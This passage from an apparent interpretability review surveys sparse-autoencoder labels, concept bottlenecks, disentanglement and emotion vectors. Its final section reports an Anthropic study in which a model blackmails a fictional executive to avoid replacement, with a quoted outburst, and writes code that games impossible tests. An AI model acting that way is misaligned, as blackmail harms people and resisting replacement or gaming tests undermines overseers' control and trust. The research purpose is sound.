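To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted an absorption if one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

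$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe correctly identifies}}$$

The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakly active. The rate rose with larger dictionaries and greater sparsity. Allowing more latents to be active reduced missed words but produced more false alarms. Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so changing the dictionary size or sparsity penalty alone is unlikely to make "starts with S" a reliable label.

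### How far two training runs agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. At that rate, about 92,000 of the labels written for one run would belong to latents with no counterpart in another. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than those using TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of latents active, even at the same level of sparsity.

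The low agreement has two possible explanations. Llama may have far more than 131,000 features, with each run finding a different selection. If so, labels from both runs could name real parts of the network. Alternatively, the runs may find the same structure but divide it up differently, in which case many of the labels name arbitrary divisions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the second explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that a latent similar to each one they studied would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable latents had little effect individually, but they reflected low-dimensional regions of activation space that recurred from run to run. In artificial data with known features,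 autoencoders could recover such a region even when no individual latent in it was reproducible.

The unstable latents were mostly active on rare surface forms, such as particular strings. The experiments on random networks showed that latents of this kind are easy to label, so a high label score does not guarantee that a latent would reappear after retraining. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On that view, "plural nouns" can be a useful label for a latent even if some good analyses of the network would not find that latent.

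### Concepts that lie on curves

Training runs with different seeds could also learn different units because some concepts do not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations on sentences that differed mainly in one continuously varying property, such as temperature, age or colour. The points lay on curved shapes, or manifolds, with similar values close together. Days of the week formed a cycle, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness along the other dimension. Moving the activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to that of the "Thursday" points changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

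An autoencoder can represent the cycle of days in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, it uses the same small group of latents for every day, and their combined values give the position in the cycle. In what they call tiling, it divides the cycle into stretches and uses a separate latent for each. Tiling makes latents easy to label, for example as "Wednesday", but the labels leave out the cycle. Two training runs could also divide the cycle at different points, which would make their latents look unrelated. Under capture, each latent is active to varying degrees on many days, so an explainer asked for a short phrase may invent a pattern.

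In practice, the researchers mostly found a mixture they call dilution, in which many redundant latents cover the same shape, some narrowly and some broadly. In artificial data made from known manifolds, with 512 latents, compact capture was best when about four latents were active at a time and worsened with fewer or more. The researchers could still recover the shapes by grouping latents that tended to activate together or to exclude one another. They consider this grouping unreliable on real models, but the best option currently available.

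Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results provide little evidence about whether "the Golden Gate Bridge" is better described by a curve than by a direction. They also call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope. But for temperature or colour, the evidence favours naming a group of latents and describing how they vary together over naming each one separately.

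### What happens when a shovel is yellow

Even if individual latents are unstable, the whole set active on an input might still have a dependable meaning. Most people would say a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so most of the latents active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" precedes it, with some extra latents for the colour.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five compatible adjectives to each. They recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. With $F(t_0)$ as the set for the noun alone and $F(t_k)$ as the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share of latents lost is

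$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

If 40 latents are active on "shovel" and 10 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the rate, meaning the fraction that become inactive, is 0.25. Bolik and colleagues report a substantial mismatch between how much the set of active latents changes and how much people think the concept has changed. But sufficiently wide autoencoders passed a similar test on artificial data, where combining two known features activated roughly the union of their latents.

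Some losses may be legitimate. For example, a latent that tracks the previous word should change between "a shovel" and "a yellow shovel", because the noun directly follows the article only in the first phrase. A TopK autoencoder cannot pass the test, because any newly active latent forces another one out. Still, the results make it risky to read a list of active latents as a list of the concepts present, as if each label could be added or removed separately.

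The researchers also compared the sets with human categories from classic psychology studies. They measured the similarity of two words by the IoU of their active latents and grouped similar words together. These groups matched categories such as "bird" no better than groups based on the original activations. Within categories, the similarity scores were essentially unrelated to how typical people judge each member to be (for example, people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin). The original activations also match typicality judgements poorly, so the autoencoder is not the only cause, and the network may organise birds differently from people.

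### The case for reading neurons directly

All these problems concern units that a second network adds to the first. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers can mostly do without the second network because the original neurons are legible. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts famous, and he started OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons with GPT-4. He now thinks the field misread the evidence from both.

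Cammarata contrasts two reasons why several things might share a neuron. Under superposition, the things are unrelated, so an observer learns almost nothing from the grouping. Under what he calls recursive generalization, a neuron begins by detecting one pattern and later detects related ones too. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

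He reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, which occur in cats' pointed faces and in the fronts of cars seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Predicting the neuron's response to new pictures like these is better evidence for the label than finding a clever phrase that fits the original ones. But the 2020 team found that the neuron responds to cat legs, which are not obviously V-shaped. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the aggregator Head Topics, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their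 common feature.

The retraining experiments bear more directly on superposition. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made architectural changes that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, they should have stayed that way. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things.

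The evidence for language models comes from audits. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that a new audit of GPT-2 XL found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. In the 2023 project, only 1.7% of that model's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure used. The model has not changed since, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

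### Replies to the essay

The main dispute is over the standard for saying that a neuron has a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but points out that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. The model changed, and Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages also depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

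Having the same auditors judge random directions in Qwen3-32B as a control would help show how much of the 90% comes from the standard. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in its neurons. If the auditors assigned one main job to random directions in Qwen3-32B much less often than to its neurons, that would be good evidence that the neurons are special.

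Nanda's second objection would apply even if the labels were right. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron's role may depend on which other neurons are active. This argument is about neurons and does not identify natural units in the residual stream, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

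Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and the essay appeared before its technical companion paper. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026 and has an interest in the claim that networks are understandable. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic reply from Hyperdimensional, allows that he may be right about the finding but wrong about its significance. Goodfire's researchers also don't share a single view of the right unit. Several of them worked on the manifold study, which proposes geometric objects rather than individual directions.

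### When a unit looks incoherent

Cammarata describes polysemanticity as often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". This is a useful warning, but the observer is only one possible cause. The person may be looking for the wrong kind of category, the tool may hide the pattern, or the unit may be badly chosen.

The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool showed only the text before each activation, not the next word, which was often "boat". Better tools would reveal which words latent 6510 misses, but those words would still not form a natural category. "Starts with S, except for words whose own latents carry the S" accurately describes the latent, but the sparsity penalty has given it an awkward boundary. If Cammarata is right, the cat-and-car neuron looked incoherent because people were trying to describe it with nouns. He suggests asking how one would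 describe a puzzling neuron without using groups of nouns.

More freedom in choosing categories also makes it easier to find a description for anything, so the new label should predict cases that nobody used in writing it. Retraining can help show whether a latent reflects structure in the network or is an artifact of the autoencoder. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this for dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and are hard to interpret from their activations. They removed these latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing an equal number of other latents' directions did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflected something in the network.

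Some of these latents still had no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of latents with opposite directions seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with each latent and asked a language model to judge which of the two meanings the resulting text fitted. The judge found 4.3% of cases unclear when the meanings came from the same text, and 71.1% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may track the current topic, though they cannot rule out an abstract property that people find hard to describe. If they are right, the unit is real, but a label for its role would be better than "casino".

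### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have made full decomposition less of a priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

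Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more of what matters. Investigators also need to explain specific incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These reasons don't show that decomposition is impossible or that Cammarata is wrong about neurons. For monitoring and investigation, a team can use a unit that is not a basic component of the network if it reliably detects the behaviour. Absorption is a reason to test that reliability directly instead of trusting the unit's label.

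## Units and slots named before training

Another way to deal with misleading labels is to choose the labels before training. A designer decides that a certain unit will stand for "bone spur" and trains the network accordingly. The human categories are then part of the specification, so nobody has to infer them from the examples that activate a unit most strongly. But a network can often reach a low training loss even if the unit encodes more than its name suggests, or something else entirely.

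### One unit for each concept

The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. A first network, $g$, turns the x-ray into ten numbers, one for each of ten concepts that radiologists had annotated in the training images, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second, smaller network, $f$, receives only these ten numbers and predicts the grade. The researchers compared three ways to train the pair:

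- Independent training fits $g$ to the annotated concepts, fits $f$ to the true concept values, and connects the two only afterwards.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the values that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once with the loss $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much errors about the concepts count.

The main attraction is that people can correct the model's concept values. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change the value for bone spurs, and $f$ will compute a new grade. The bottleneck also caused little loss of accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint model had a typical error (RMSE) of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a network without concepts. On photographs of 200 bird species, it got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5%.

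A name can be slightly wrong before training starts. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. The target for the "black wings" unit is therefore a fact about the species, and any clue to the species, even the beak, helps to predict it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) mapped the pixels that influenced a "wing pattern" unit. The maps covered the whole bird, perhaps for this reason. They add that existing methods for making such maps may not suit bottleneck models.

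### Extra information in the exact value

Many concepts are simply present or absent, but a unit can take any value in between, and $f$ can use the differences. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model that classifies people as male or female. Its "young" unit also encodes the name of a basketball team, which raises the score for "male". Suppose the four groups below are equally common and such a unit takes these values:

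| Person | True value of "young" | Unit's value | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older woman | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Older man | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Young woman | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Young man | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded value is always right, so the unit has perfect concept accuracy, but the exact value also reveals the person's sex. This leakage makes interventions unreliable too. If a user confirms that the young woman is young by setting the unit to 1, its value moves closer to the one for young men, and $f$ may change its answer to "male".

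Margeloiu and colleagues found strong leakage in jointly trained x-ray models with only one concept each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single unit in each model must therefore have carried much more information about the grade than the concept it was named after. Sequential and independent training gave results much closer to those for the true concepts.

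Leakage can also occur when the units and the network that uses them are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained two units to recognise handwritten 4s and 5s, using data with no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both units was always 0. A second network, trained afterwards on the units' outputs, still predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The researchers explain that a unit's output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, and this distance varies with the shape of the digit. Someone who saw only the 69% might conclude that being a 4 or a 5 was relevant to the answers.

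Rounding the outputs before passing them on removes much of this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy on tasks with irrelevant concepts back to nearly 0.5. Rounding helps less when there are many units, because a long list of zeros and ones can also describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about handwritten digits.

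### Measuring leakage and removing it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a unit reveals about the final answer than the true concept does. With $\hat{c}_i$ for the unit's value, $c_i$ for the true concept and $y$ for the answer, the concepts-task leakage score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

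Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example with the "young" unit, the answer is a person's sex, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. The unit's value gives that whole bit while the person's true age group gives none of it, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score, for interconcept leakage, compares how much information the units give about one another with how much the true concepts give about one another.

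These scores can detect differences that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with a tenth of the other's $\lambda$. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the model with the larger $\lambda$ did as well as a final network trained on true concepts, while the model with the smaller $\lambda$ was 67 percentage points less accurate. They list weak concept supervision as one of four causes of leakage, along with values that can express more than the concept, an incomplete list of concepts, and a final network unsuited to the true relationship between concepts and answer.

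A low leakage score is not enough to show that a model works as its concept names suggest. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four architectures scored 0.0017 for concepts-task leakage, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck model, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their own leakage measure varied with the classifier they used to compute it.

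The usual loss requires a unit to contain the information about its concept but does not stop it from containing other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore add a penalty that pulls the unit towards one fixed value for each value of the concept. For the "young" unit, this would pull 0.6 and 0.9 towards the same value.

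On MPI3D, a set of pictures with known factors, the task was to name an object's shape, and the researchers left the object's horizontal position off the list of concepts. The units of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about this position, and with the strongest penalty they removed none. The penalty also lowered task accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the listed concepts gave little information about the shape. On CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs, the strongest penalty reduced the corresponding measure of leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The method thus enforces a real bottleneck on simple synthetic pictures but has so far made little difference on more varied ones.

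### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Almudévar and colleagues think the lost accuracy shows that the model has stopped using information outside its concepts, so they do not regard it as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that few people will use a model that is much less accurate as a result.

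In one experiment, the models had only 22 bird concepts instead of the usual 112. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional, unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its named units recognised their concepts about as well as the bottleneck model's did. In models with so many unnamed units, correcting the named ones often has little effect on the output. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a second task loss, computed after replacing the predicted concepts with their true values, so that $f$ learned to use them. With this loss, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species, compared with 2.0 without it.

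These results show that a model can leak and still respond sensibly to interventions. The named concepts still do not explain the decision as originally promised, because the additional 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations will be partial but argues that a less accurate model with the same incomplete list of concepts would explain no more.

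Interventions during training can largely determine what a unit represents. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but regularly replaced the values of certain neurons with the true values of assigned concepts. The neurons' own values came to predict those concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The method still required concept annotations, so it saved no labelling.

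### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The name is still correct after rounding in the leakage examples, but not in a reasoning shortcut. Reasoning shortcuts affect neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network recognises concepts and fixed rules compute the answer from them. The training data may label only the answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. One of its examples is a model that sees images of handwritten digits and learns only from their sum.

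Suppose the training data contain three kinds of pairs: 1 and 4 with the answer 5, 2 and 3 with the answer 5, and 1 and 2 with the answer 3. Suppose also that the network reads all images of a digit the same way. If it reads a 1 as $a$, it must read a 2 as $3-a$, a 3 as $2+a$, and a 4 as $5-a$ to get the sums right. No reading can be negative, so $a$ must be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| Image | Correct reading | $a=0$ | $a=2$ | $a=3$ |
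|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer for a new pair, 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

All four readings give perfect answers on the training pairs, so they all have the lowest possible loss, and more training on the same pairs would not favour the correct one. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) formally establish this link between shortcuts and the optima of the loss in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In this example, every training pair has one odd digit (1 or 3) and one even digit (2 or 4), so the network can raise its readings for one group and lower them for the other by the same amount without changing any sum.

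A pair from within one group breaks the symmetry. If the training data include 1 and 3 with the answer 4, then $a + (2+a) = 4$, so $a$ must be 1. Labelling a single image of a 1 as "1" would also be enough here. Adding a second task may not be enough. Learning that the product of 1 and 2 is 2 rules out $a=0$ and $a=3$, but not $a=2$, which swaps the two digits. With many concepts and rules, it is hard to tell whether the data are sufficient. The 2026 analysis proves that deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding a minimal repair is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

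*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can also satisfy rules trivially. For instance, a model whose "red light" unit is never active always complies with the rule "if there is a red light, stop".

Checking a network's reasoning from concepts to answer will not reveal a shortcut. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into human terms gives the same result as translating its inputs and reasoning from there. If the network reads a 1 and a 4 as "2" and "3", a user who adds those numbers also gets 5, so the step from concepts to answer meets this definition. The paper therefore also requires a sound translation, in which the word and the unit apply to the same objects. Verifying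 that requires comparing the concept units with the images. People may not think to do so because, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns, they are likely to take concept names at face value.

### Dimensions that can rotate

Annotating concepts is expensive, so some researchers have tried to learn one unit per factor of variation, such as an object's size or brightness, without labels. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short vector $z$ and reconstructs the image from it. Its loss also pushes the vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian with independent dimensions. The representation is disentangled if each dimension corresponds to one factor.

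The difficulty is already visible in two dimensions. Suppose $z_1$ is size and $z_2$ is brightness, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is $(\text{Var}(z_2) - \text{Var}(z_1))/2 = 0$, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. As with the residual stream, the output stays the same if the decoder undoes the rotation, so both versions fit the data equally well. But raising $w_1$ by 1 raises both size and brightness by 0.71, so neither word is the right name for $w_1$.

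In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that independent latent variables can be mixed without changing their distribution. If there are at least two such variables, they have a probability density, and nothing restricts how they produce the data, then infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve their distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. The variables need not be Gaussian, because one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate them together, and convert them back. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

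The theorem is compatible with training methods that favour some axes over others. A standard variational autoencoder can do this, for example, because it gives each dimension its own independent uncertainty. Without further assumptions, though, nothing guarantees that the favoured axes will be the designer's. Requiring the dimensions to be uncorrelated does not guarantee this either, as $w_1$ and $w_2$ show. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a model that decorrelates its dimensions and could still predict each of three digit concepts from any one of those dimensions.

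Data from several environments can rule out some rotations. Suppose that in a second collection of images, the variance of size is 4 and that of brightness is still 1. The covariance of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is then $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, so they are no longer independent. If the true factors are independent in both collections, the only rotations left are those that reorder the axes or reverse their direction. Ruling out curved transformations generally requires more environments or restrictions on the decoder. Researchers must also know which environment each image comes from, and they must still look at the results to decide which axis to call "size".

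A few labels can put a chosen concept on a chosen axis. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders on colours and pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first axis. About 83 labels for some 96,000 training examples were enough. But when they deleted that axis from one model, the reconstruction error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan, because the labels had not kept other colours off the axis. A second design, which also pushed all colours away from the axis during training, allowed them to delete red without damaging cyan. It remains to be tested whether so few labels would be enough for a less clear-cut concept in a large model.

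### Slots that can trade places

One "size" dimension is not enough for a picture of three objects with different sizes. Slot-based models therefore reserve several vectors, or slots, each intended for one object. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used version, which works as follows:

1. An image network computes a vector for each location in the picture.
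2. Each slot starts as a random draw from the same Gaussian distribution.
3. For each location, the model computes how well it matches every slot. A softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Each slot is updated using an average of the locations, weighted by its shares.
5. After several rounds of steps 3 and 4, a decoder turns each slot into part of a picture, and the parts together reconstruct the image.

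If there are two slots and a location on a ball scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, its shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The first slot therefore takes in most of the information from that location, and over several rounds it can come to represent the whole ball.

All slots go through the same operations, so swapping the starting vectors of two slots swaps their final contents and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Seven slots can be arranged in 5,040 equivalent orders. "Slot 3 is the ball" may be true for one image and false for the next, or even for the same image with new random starting vectors. Averaging slot 3 over a dataset, or finding the images that activate it most, would mix unrelated objects.

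A slot's name has to depend on its content instead of its number. A researcher can train one classifier to recognise balls from slot vectors and apply it to every slot. If the training images have labelled objects, an algorithm can find the matching between slots and objects with the lowest total error, so the order of the slots does not matter. In a video, each slot can start from its final value in the previous frame, which helps it stay with the same object. The designer could also give every slot its own learned starting vector. Slot 3 would then differ from the others, but it might specialise in the left side of the picture instead of in balls, and the number of slots would be fixed.

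Even the word "object" may not fit what a slot represents. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and a model might reconstruct a car well with one slot for the whole car or with separate slots for the body and the wheels. Training on outlines drawn by people would settle which division to use, but people would have to draw them.

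## Words for emotions and other mental states as labels

Nobody can check the label "desperate" on a unit as directly as a radiologist can check the label "bone spur" against the x-ray, because "desperate" describes a state of mind, and it is unclear whether a network has any.

AI researchers named parts of programs after mental states long before large networks existed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the practice in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, himself most of all. McDermott said the researcher should call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The programmer chose UNDERSTAND in the hope that the loop would one day deserve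 the name, but other people take the name to mean that it already does. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), named after a phrase of McDermott's, reproduces the main passage.

McDermott also criticised semantic networks, which store knowledge as named nodes joined by named links. One such network might include the statement that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, explains that the HAPPINESS node contains only a suggestive English name. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the statement becomes "HAPPINESS is a G1073", which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

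Researchers who label a unit in a trained network have an advantage over McDermott's programmers because they can measure the unit's activations and effects. But his test is still useful. If a claim about the "desperate" vector becomes much less convincing when the vector is called G0034, readers were relying on the word as well as the measurements.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

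Every word on the list gets a vector, whether or not the model uses that concept for anything else. Stories about Tuesdays, for example, would presumably produce a Tuesday vector. So the evidence that "desperate" is a good label has to come from how the vector behaves on other material.

In a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Top examples like these do not show how many passages linked to that emotion the vector misses. Similar emotions also had similar vectors, but this is weaker evidence because words with related meanings often have similar vectors in language models, even when they do not name emotions.

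A more demanding test changed only the dose in a prompt where a user says they have taken Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. No emotion word changed, so the vectors cannot simply be responding to vocabulary. But the label "danger" would fit this result as well as "afraid". To separate the two, one could test the "afraid" vector on a character with a phobia of something harmless and another who is in danger without knowing it.

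Anthropic also offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The activity of the emotion vectors strongly predicted which option the model preferred, and steering with the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option. These results support labeling the vectors as pleasant or unpleasant emotions, but they give little evidence that "proud" is a better name for a given vector than "happy".

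Some vectors were also active in situations that involved the assistant. "Surprised" spiked when a user mentioned an attached contract that was missing. "Desperate" became active late in a coding session, when the model detected that it was using up its token budget. These cases are good evidence for the labels because they are very different from the stories used to produce the vectors.

### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

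In the best-known experiments, which concern blackmail, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. Emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace it and that the chief technology officer overseeing the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read desperate emails from other people, such as one in which the officer begged a colleague to keep quiet. It spiked again while the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

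Without steering, the model used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of the model and reports that the released version rarely behaves this way.

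Blackmail also became more common when the researchers added a moderate amount of the "angry" vector or reduced the "nervous" one, so a higher rate of blackmail is not enough to show that a vector deserves the name "desperate". The way the behaviour changed is more informative. With strong "angry" steering, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. An angry person might well do that, but someone desperate to avoid replacement would have a reason to keep the secret as a threat.

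The second set of experiments used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to sum lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. It wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, so the code passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector was weakly active on the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model's reasoning turned to the option of cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating across a set of such tasks, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

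Reducing "calm" and increasing "desperate" raised cheating by the same amount but had different effects on the text. Reducing "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters and celebrations when the tests passed, while increasing "desperate" sometimes produced reasoning that read as composed and methodical. The "desperate" vector therefore does more than make the model write in a desperate style. But most people would not predict the composed tone from the label.

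### From an active vector to a desperate model

Anthropic states that none of this shows whether language models feel anything or have subjective experiences. It uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human ones and that representations of emotion concepts drive. A reader who sees a graph of the "desperate" vector may still conclude that the model was desperate. That conclusion depends on at least six claims:

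1. The vector is active in situations that would make a person desperate.
2. Strengthening the vector makes the model behave more as a desperate person might.
3. The vector has this effect in ordinary runs, when nobody is steering.
4. When the model decides to blackmail or cheat, the vector represents the assistant's state and not someone else's.
5. The assistant's state is also the model's state.
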